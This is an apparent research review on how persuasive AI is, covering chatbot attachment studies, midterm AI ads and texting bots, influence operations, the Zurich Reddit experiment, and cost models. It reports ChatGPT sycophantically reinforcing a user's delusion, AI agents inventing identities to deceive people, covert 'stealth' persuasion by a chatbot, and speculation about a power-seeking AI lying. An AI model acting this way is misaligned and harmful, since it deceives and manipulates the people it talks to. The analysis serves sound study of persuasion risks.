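*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled listening does not make video conversations more persuasive, although the paper gives several reasons to expect that it would. Someone who feels heard may become less defensive, think harder about the message and form a better opinion of the persuader. Deep canvassing combines listening with personal stories, so its effect may come from the stories. A chatbot's patience may likewise make it good company without making people more likely to believe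 it.

Giving an AI a voice may strengthen its relationship with users more than it strengthens its arguments. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people were more likely to treat ChatGPT as a social partner when they spoke to it than when they typed. The share of participants who used it as a companion at least once a month rose from about 40% to nearly 70% between May 2024 and mid-2025, a period when OpenAI improved its voice features. But people who want company may prefer to speak, and a single companionable message was enough to count as companion use.

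In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial that avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to speak or type. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. So a lifelike voice did not simply make people more attached. In every group, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may also have used it more.

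None of these experiments involved friends. As evidence that relationships can make messages unusually effective, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study of texts that people sent their friends before the 2018 US midterm elections. That study measured whether the friends voted, not whether they changed their minds. A friend's text may work because it reminds someone of a duty they already accept, or because they would be embarrassed to tell the friend they hadn't voted. A chatbot can send the same reminder, but few people would be embarrassed to admit that to a chatbot they had just started talking to.

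### Attachment without a shared past

People can nevertheless become attached to chatbots. Psychologists identify attachment by signs such as wanting to stay close to someone and feeling distressed when apart. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that all four standard signs appear among users of AI companions, and that the companions make people want to look after them. Someone who feels responsible for an AI might take risks for it that they would not take for a tool.

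The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested how people become attached to AI. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make warmer and colder versions. The warm ones joked, expressed emotions and gradually revealed more about their supposed lives, while the cold ones were formal. In the main experiment, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

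In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. Most of that rise came in the final week, so some of it may have been reluctance to give up a routine. Over the month, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Human friendships also lose their novelty, but friends usually come to understand each other better.

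At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. About 23% of those who talked to it for the month showed a pattern that the researchers consider a sign of dependence, wanting the AI more while liking it less. Extreme warmth put people off, and attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version.

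The model, Llama 3.1 70B, was far less capable than the best systems of 2025. So people can become attached to an AI that is not especially intelligent, and more warmth does not always help.

Surprisingly, memory also mostly had no effect on participants' attachment, though they easily noticed whether the model could remember their earlier chats. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots received summaries of the earlier conversations, some received facts from a long questionnaire, and others received no information about the person.

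People felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent with each session, and both ratings rose about equally fast in all three groups. Every group talked to a chatbot, so some of the rise may have come from growing used to the task or the questions. Even so, the results suggest a bond can grow when only the human remembers earlier conversations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research suggesting that such bonds take about a week of regular use to form.

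Regular use may also weaken one of people's best defences, which is asking someone else. In the five-day trial, people whose chatbot knew nothing about them, or only remembered earlier chats, became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests that agreeable AI can make dealing with people seem like hard work. It includes a three-week experiment with 1,400 US adults, some of whom talked to an AI that uncritically agreed with them. Friends are often the first to notice when someone is being deceived, so a person who stops confiding in them is easier to mislead.

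Users' reaction to losing GPT-4o showed how strongly people can become attached to an AI outside experiments. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend or partner, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still have been hundreds of thousands of people, and free users could no longer choose it.

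The protesters made a large company reverse its decision, but there is no evidence that GPT-4o planned this, and some protesters may have just preferred its writing.

### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

Some people come to trust a chatbot far more than they should. In August 2025 the *New York Times* described a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks and became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He warned the authorities of a supposed danger to computer security, and the delusion ended only after he consulted Google's Gemini.

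*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) mentions well-known cases in which chatbots allegedly contributed to psychotic episodes or suicide. These cases are good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but we can't tell from them how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people, but many of them would have been ill without a chatbot.

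Scott Alexander tried to estimate the number of cases in which AI played a part by surveying about 4,000 of his readers on people they knew. He arrived at roughly one new case a year for every 10,000 people, or one for every 100,000 if he counted only those with no earlier sign of risk. The estimate depends on rough guesses about how many people each reader knows well enough to notice a case.

In the recruiter's case, ChatGPT mostly kept agreeing with an idea that he had developed in conversation with it, which does not suggest skilled manipulation. If excessive agreement is the main cause of such delusions, a more intelligent model would not necessarily be more dangerous in this way, and developers could make it safer by training it to disagree.

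### From liking to taking a risk

Researchers have often measured liking and attachment, but neither predicts well whether people will do what an AI asks. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked the warm versions of the AI more but did not find them more helpful.

There is also good evidence that people rely on AI for advice. Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed these subjects said they had followed its advice, compared with 60% in a control group that had talked about hobbies. The share was still above 60% for advice that a language model rated as high-stakes because it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the share who said they followed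 its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The participants knew they were talking to an AI and had only 20 minutes of shared history with it. But they reported their own behaviour, and some may already have planned to see a doctor or apply for a new job. The advice was mostly sensible, so the results do not show how many people would follow bad advice. In the Google DeepMind trial, people were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from a chatbot with information about them than from one without it.

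Changing what someone believes may not change what they do. In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations people said they learned the most from also changed their attitudes the most (a correlation of 0.85), but were no better at changing their behaviour. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to act, for example by signing a petition.

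*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested more directly whether people who trust an AI will do what it asks. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, believing both were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI with an invented job, family and home. Participants trusted the AI more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. The difference was about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps.

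In this experiment, the AI made up for its lack of a body and a past by lying about them. When it forgot someone's name, it could apologise for being forgetful and carry on. But the favour it asked for, installing an app, was small. In the study's interviews, people from real romance-scam operations said that workers used ChatGPT to help write messages but that experienced humans took over when it was time to get the victim's money, evidently because the gangs did not yet trust AI with that step.

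None of these experiments asked people to risk their savings, job or safety on the word of something they knew was an AI, and it would be hard to get ethical approval for one that did. The recruiter who warned the authorities shows that some people will risk a great deal, but one case can't show how many would.

### What intelligence can replace and what takes time

Greater intelligence can reduce the need for trust. If an AI gives an engineer a proof that a computer can check, the engineer does not need to trust the AI. A more capable AI could make more of its claims checkable, and its good advice would also earn it a reputation for competence sooner. It might also be better at working out which manager the engineer already trusts, or at inventing a consistent past for itself.

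No matter how intelligent an AI is, people can learn how it behaves when a lot is at stake only by watching it in such situations, which may be rare. A very intelligent AI's good behaviour might deserve less trust than a simpler one's, because the more intelligent AI would be better at recognising when honesty benefited it only temporarily. A careful organisation would therefore limit how much harm the AI could do, however long it had behaved well.

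But people often trust before they have good reason to. Participants felt closer to chatbots within five days, and most said they followed advice from one after 20 minutes. The lack of a shared history is therefore a fairly small obstacle to everyday reliance. It may be a much larger one for an AI that needs a stranger to break the rules at short notice. An assistant that the engineer has used every working day for a year will already have had enough time to build trust.

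## What deployed systems have achieved outside the laboratory

In experiments, AI has out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Political campaigns, propagandists, companies and fraudsters all have strong reasons to use AI this persuasive, but Tadepalli looked for its effects in politics and social media and concluded that the success in experiments has not carried over to either. Much of the evidence comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026.

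### Advertisements in the midterms

Tadepalli, citing the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. The group counts advertisements that campaigns "generated or enhanced" with AI tools, so AI may have made only part of some of them. The group's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed 164 such advertisements in early September. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported that the count had reached 220 by mid-October, at a cost of $137 million.

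*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 elections, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 in 2024. *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports that spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by late October, so AI-generated ads made up less than 3% of the total.

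About 90% of the AI advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates shown most often in deepfakes (realistic fake images or video), won a Senate seat in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

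Republicans might have done slightly worse without the advertisements, so the losses do not show that the advertisements had no effect. Even if AI had made these advertisements twice as effective as ordinary ones, the benefit would have been about that of raising total spending by less than 3%, which is too small to detect in an election result.

The advertisements also tested a different skill from the one AI showed in the laboratory. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* on how Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. That kind of attack predates AI, and an advertisement cannot answer a viewer's objections. AI made the pictures cheaper, but this gives little evidence about how well it can argue.

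Labels probably did not reduce the advertisements' effect much. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they contained AI material, though some viewers presumably guessed that they did.

### What the polling errors show

Tadepalli's favourite evidence against AI advertisements having changed minds late in the campaign is that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Republicans paid for most of the advertisements, so they should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked.

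This argument applies only to persuasion late in the campaign. Someone won over by an advertisement in September would have told pollsters in October that they were voting Republican, so the polls would have been just as accurate. Polls are also wrong for many other reasons.

Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their polls from the last three weeks by an average of 3.5 points. Polls since 1998 have typically been wrong by about 2.8 points, in either direction. Morris attributes most of the error to pollsters' predictions of who would vote. In Morris's own surveys, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. The pollsters had therefore reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. Those who relied most on people's past voting seem to have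 done worst.

Morris also checked how many of Trump's 2024 voters had switched sides. In mid-October, 9% of those who said they would definitely vote planned to support a Democrat for the House of Representatives, and about 7% of the Trump voters who turned out did so. Late Republican messages could have brought a few of them back, but the difference is within the margin of error. The polls make a large late swing towards Republicans unlikely, but we cannot tell from them whether AI advertisements had a small effect.

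### Conversations by text message

Some campaigns also used chatbots to text with voters, which is much closer to the experiments. According to Tadepalli, one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports more favourable figures from Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting company Vector Political. Santalucia said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Ten short texts might take only a few minutes, so people may have been less absorbed than Tadepalli's figure suggests. Santalucia also sells the service and has a reason to make it sound popular.

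If a campaign texted 100,000 people, Tadepalli's rates imply that 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would have a long conversation. If the chatbot changed the votes of one in ten of those people, it would gain 17 to 34 votes. A chatbot that persuaded all of them would gain at most 340. Northeastern Global News reports in *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* that ordinary campaign texts, which need no reply, raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms. That is 250 extra voters per 100,000, although getting supporters to vote is a different task from changing minds.

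The campaigns also gave up part of what makes AI persuasive by keeping their texts short. Tom Carroll, who runs the texting company Convos, told Javaid that the era of long political texts was over. His company advises that bots begin with a sentence, an introduction and a question. In the laboratory, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write short messages at a human pace. The texting bots still replied quickly, within 30 seconds in Convos's case, but their short messages left little room for facts.

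CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that many of the chatbots mainly recorded what voters cared about and only sometimes tried to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them to help voters feel that his campaign was listening. The low reply rate therefore shows how hard it is to start a conversation by text, but not how persuasive the chatbots were once people replied.

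### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda care less than political candidates about embarrassment or telling the truth. In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on such operations, describing five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI as an investigator, had published in 2020. The scale grades how far an operation spreads:

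1. It stays within one community on one platform.
2. It either reaches several communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its first audience.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream news media repeat its claims.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat them.
6. It leads to a change in policy or another concrete response, or it includes a call for violence.

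Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI's later reports describe more operations but not much more success. In October 2024 the company said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, but had seen no sign that AI was helping them build viral audiences. In February 2025 it described a Chinese operation that had placed articles criticising the United States in mainstream Latin American news outlets. This operation had wider reach than any of the first five operations, but publication does not show that readers believed the articles.

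A February 2026 report shows that refusals do not always stop an operation. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

These reports are good evidence that AI does not automatically give propaganda an audience. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because the Breakout Scale measures reach. An operation that privately won over three government ministers might score only 1, while a story that newspapers repeated to mock it could score 4. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and the most skilful ones may be the hardest to catch. Some operators may run open models on their own computers, where OpenAI can't see them.

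Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found arguing against limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China. He doubts that a post from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind on the subject. He may be right, but people often can't remember where they picked up an opinion, so our impressions are a poor guide to whether such posts persuade anyone.

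### The experiment on Reddit

The most striking field result in AI's favour comes from an experiment that University of Zurich researchers should not have run. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view.

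The AI accounts invented identities to suit their arguments. Linch's examples include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In the researchers' draft results, the accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users.

The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some may have confided painful experiences to what they thought was a fellow victim. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, many people condemned it and Reddit threatened legal action. The university then formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish, so no journal has reviewed the results.

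Linch compares the forum result, which was at the 98th percentile, with an OpenAI test in which paid raters judged arguments like those on the forum and placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the gap is about 1.3 standard deviations. But OpenAI's raters judged the quality of arguments, while the forum's users reported changes in their own views, so the gap may not mean that AI is more persuasive outside the laboratory.

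The comparison with other users is also less impressive than it sounds, because the Zurich researchers worked systematically to win deltas, whereas many ordinary users comment to make a joke, ask a question or pass the time. The forum also attracts people who say they are willing to change their minds. Still, the result shows that AI can persuade people who have not signed up for an experiment, at least where they have asked for arguments.

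Linch reasonably argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because an AI trying to take power would also lie. Few ethical experiments could test such deception. But the draft results do not separate the effect of the invented identities from that of the arguments. A chatbot posing as a trauma counsellor might win trust that an honest chatbot could not, or the same arguments might have worked without the lie.

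### Sales, debts and fraud

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues report an experiment in which either a chatbot or a person made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When customers did not know they were talking to a machine, the chatbot sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%.

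That drop is far larger than the effect of AI labels on written political arguments. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. An unwanted sales call is easy to end, and a label may matter most when people want a reason to hang up. But the chatbot followed a tightly structured script, and today's models can do much more.

Collecting debts is hard because people have to hand over money and get nothing new in return. In *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues found that AI callers were substantially worse than people at getting borrowers to pay what they owed. Human callers who took over from the AI after a few days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less. The researchers suggest that people feel less bound by a promise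 to a machine. This is some of the best evidence that AI lacks a kind of social power that people have, although the AI callers were less capable than the best current models.

Newer models have increased sales in online shops. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding language models to seven parts of a large shopping site in 2023 and 2024 raised sales by between 0% and 16.3%. But a chatbot can increase sales by answering a question about sizes, without changing what anyone wants. The shoppers had also come to the site on their own, so the AI did not have to attract their attention.

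Criminals have used AI to commit fraud by impersonating people their victims already trust. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes. The case is not evidence that an AI system planned the deception or came up with anything persuasive to say.

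A 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues compared AI with human experts at writing phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. The emails went to 101 volunteers. About 54% clicked the link in the AI-written emails and 54% in the experts' emails, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. AI matched the experts at a fraction of the cost but did not surpass them. Clicking a link also takes much less trust than sending savings to a stranger, and romance-scam gangs have preferred to use experienced humans for that step.

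### Why the field results are weaker

Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. With $1 million, a campaign could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That would be useful in a close race, but it is a modest gain given that AI makes the conversation itself almost free.

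Rivals also compete for attention. One voter in Cleveland told Javaid that she received up to five political texts a day and had no idea who was sending them. Jessica Alter, who co-founded a group that helps Democratic campaigns with technology, thinks that campaigns have overused texting and that AI should not be used to "rescue channels that people already hate". A more intelligent AI might write a better first message, but that won't help much if people delete it unread.

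The problem largely disappears when people start the conversation. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 people surveyed in May 2026 said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 political questions a week. By July, Santalucia's company had held at most about 30,000 conversations that year.

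Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) mentions a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor and uploaded his ballot to Claude for help. He had already given Claude his attention and at least some trust. Claude was presumably not trying to get anyone elected, but a chatbot with its own aims would have been far better placed to influence his vote than one that texted him uninvited. Simon's argument is therefore strong for an AI that has to approach strangers but much weaker for one that people already consult.

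Poor deployment explains what happened in the midterms better than refusals do, because campaigns used chatbots for short messages with modest aims. Refusals probably explain little, since the leading models will almost always argue for ordinary political positions when asked. Refusals may matter more for fraud and extremist recruitment.

Campaigns may also have used AI in ways that were hard to see. Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology and so has an interest in its success, reports that campaigns mostly use AI behind the scenes. Some use it to analyse canvassers' conversations and work out whom to approach and how. If a canvasser then wins someone over, the canvasser gets the credit. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that Trump's 2016 campaign seemed to neglect data but actually relied heavily on digital advertising, and warns that the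 most important uses of AI in 2026 may stay hidden until 2027 or later.

Small effects are also very hard to detect. If about half of people vote, a simple experiment would need roughly 630,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in turnout of 0.25 percentage points. Detecting a change of 0.03 points, close to the 34 votes per 100,000 in the earlier example, would take more than 40 million people in each group.

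Linch gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the world than to the experiments, and estimates that current systems are somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. The estimate seems reasonable given Linch's broad definition of persuasion, since getting a hearing is an important social skill, but it is probably too low for how well AI argues once someone is listening. Linch also acknowledges that experiments and current uses may not show everything the latest models can do.

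### How to tell the explanations apart

Texting campaigns could run a useful experiment at little extra cost. A human usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over only if the voter replies. A campaign could send everyone the same first message and then randomly assign those who reply to an AI persuader, a skilled human or a conversation about something unrelated. Because the assignment happens after the reply, the three groups would be equally willing to talk. Researchers would then survey everyone who had replied, including people who soon stopped replying, and check the public records of who voted.

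| Main explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| People don't start conversations | Few reply, but AI clearly beats the human among those who do |
| People don't stay | AI's lead is small overall and grows when the campaign finds ways to keep people talking |
| Rival messages cancel the effect | AI leads at first, but its lead fades faster in hard-fought races |
| Campaigns use AI badly | AI does much better when it can write longer messages and has a clear instruction to persuade |
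| AI's skill does not carry over from the laboratory | AI does no better than the human, even with good instructions and people who keep talking |

A company could randomly divide its customers between an AI and its best salespeople, then compare how much each group of customers buys and returns over the following year. Some companies may already have done this, but they have little reason to share the results with competitors. Campaigns are secretive too. Santalucia says his clients don't want to give away their "secret sauce" and aren't sure how the public would react if it knew.

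## Many conversations at once compared with one charismatic person

A canvasser can hold only one conversation at a time, while CBS News reports that campaign chatbots can hold thousands in a day. An AI that held millions of conversations might influence a country without being especially charming, but only if enough people were willing to talk to it.

### Reach multiplied by effect

A simple formula separates the number of people an AI talks to from its effect on each one:

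average change in a population = share reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose an AI texts a million people and 1.7% reply, as in one midterm campaign. If each of them has a full conversation that shifts their attitude by 12.9 points out of 100, AI's average effect in the laboratory, the average attitude among the million shifts by 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.22 points. When the effect on those who replied fades to 1.9 points after ten months, the average shift falls to about 0.03 points.

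Even these figures are probably too high, since many people who reply soon stop, and the reply rate itself may be too high. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes an AI assistant that texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and got just over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9%. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms*, Santalucia's texting company sent 2.5 million texts to get its 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, at most 1.2 conversations per 100 texts.

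Doubling any factor in the formula doubles the result, but some factors have much more room to grow:

| Factor | In the illustration | Highest possible value | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who engage | 1.7% | 100% | 59 times |
| Share of the effect that lasts ten months | 15% | 100% | 7 times |
| Effect per conversation | 12.9 points | 50 points, if listeners start at 50 on average | 4 times |

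If only 1.7% of people replied to an AI, it would shift the average by 0.85 points even if it won complete agreement from everyone who did. If half the population talked to an AI that was only as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public, with an effect of 4.7 points, the average would shift by 2.35 points.

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) makes the same argument about online content in general. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

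### Talking to the same people again

Repeated conversations might stop the effect from fading. If it fades at a steady rate, falling from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months, about 82.6% of it remains from one month to the next. A monthly conversation that only restored the original effect would keep it between 10.7 and 12.9 points. If each conversation instead added another 12.9 points, the effect would approach 12.9 / (1 − 0.826), or about 74 points. Someone who starts in the middle of the scale can move only 50 points, so later conversations would have to add less.

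Keeping people talking is also difficult. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults signed up through a survey company to discuss one topic with an AI in four weekly conversations. Only 814 of the 2,644 who registered completed all four. At that rate, about 5,200 of the 17,000 people in the illustration would do so.

A chatbot that people already use doesn't have this problem. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built one and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued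 against their view.

The eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The quiet chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy.

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Being assigned to the quiet chatbot raised the share of people who heard its argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If those extra people had responded as strongly as people did to the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Brief remarks may be less persuasive, since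 the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The quiet chatbot still had a larger effect than the texting campaign in the illustration. Its effect was about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 1.25 points out of 100, which is more than five times the 0.22 points from texting. The effect per person was tiny, but everyone was already using the chatbot. The comparison is rough because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and the chatbot's true effect could have been close to zero.

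### The cost of persuading one person

The estimate that AI persuades voters more cheaply than advertisements comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot, and assumed that each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points:

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
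|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same kind of advertisement, offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation. Making it free would cut the cost of persuading one voter by only $1, because nearly all the money is spent on getting people to talk to it.

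To get the $100 figure for advertisements, Chen and colleagues assumed that a video would be only 1% as effective in real life as in their experiment, but they assumed that a chatbot would be fully as effective. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts, whose median guess was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and a chatbot that found people through unpaid advertisements would need a lasting effect of about 50 percentage points to match it. The researchers chose figures that favoured AI to avoid underestimating the risk, so the study does not establish that AI is cheaper.

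Finding enough people is also hard. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to gain roughly 5,500 votes. The researchers showed 8,253 people an advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000 votes. That could decide a close election but would not transform a country's politics.

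### What parallel copies add

Running many copies also lets an AI learn which messages work. Detecting a 1-point difference between two messages takes about 10,000 listeners for each, or 20,000 in total, which is more than the 17,000 people in the illustration. If chatbots really receive 650,000 political questions a week, a company that handled all of them could test about 65 messages weekly. A single speaker could not collect that much evidence, though the company would still have to find out whether people had changed their minds.

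A company can also give every copy the same instructions, while a campaign has to train each canvasser separately. This probably makes little difference to average persuasiveness, since human persuaders within the same group differed so little in the laboratory. Consistency makes secret persuasion easier to detect. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can send a chatbot the same questions over time and notice when its answers become more political.

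Bringing people together may be a more important advantage. Suppose an AI talks privately to a lawyer who dislikes a new law, an accountant with free evenings and a retired organiser who misses the work. They don't know each other, but the AI could introduce them and help them start a campaign. A group of 17,000 people contains about 144 million possible pairs, far more than any human organiser could consider. The AI would need accurate information about people and enough of their trust to make an introduction, but not much charm. There is little evidence yet of how well this would work.

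### Networks of artificial people

Copies can also pretend to be separate people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a "swarm" as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, work towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. They worry that such a swarm could sway people by making an unpopular opinion look popular, because people often base their opinions on what others seem to believe.

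Human-run networks have struggled to do this. According to the same paper, 1% of users saw 70% of the material from a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. AI makes fake people cheaper and more varied, but they still need an audience. The paper also suggests that a swarm could run millions of small experiments to improve its messages. That may be possible for likes and clicks, but a million comparisons that each needed 20,000 listeners would take 20 billion listeners.

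*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested on a small scale whether staged agreement makes an AI more persuasive. An AI tried to change people's attitudes to their eating habits, and in some conversations a second AI agent played another listener. After a friendly icebreaker, people changed their attitudes more if the second agent gave in than if it held out. Compared with people who had no second agent, those who saw it give in did not change significantly more, while those who saw it hold out changed less. Visible disagreement may therefore reduce persuasion more than staged agreement increases it.

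In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale (*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*). They expect people and AI to work together first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, and AI supplying translation and large numbers of messages. If they are right, AI will at first let people use their social skill on a larger scale instead of replacing it.

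### What a leader can do that private chats cannot

In the laboratory, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups. But a movement needs supporters who act, and especially ones who recruit others. If each follower recruits an average of R more, and R is below 1, every person won over at the start eventually produces

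1 / (1 − R)

followers, including that first person. This gives two followers when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the movement keeps growing until it runs short of people to recruit.

The formula for average change leaves out recruitment, so it would underestimate the influence of an AI whose listeners persuaded their friends. But listeners who change their minds may not try to persuade anyone else, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that attitude change did not predict action. A charismatic leader gives followers a reason to recruit, such as a shared identity or the hope of impressing other members, which a chat about the minimum wage may not provide.

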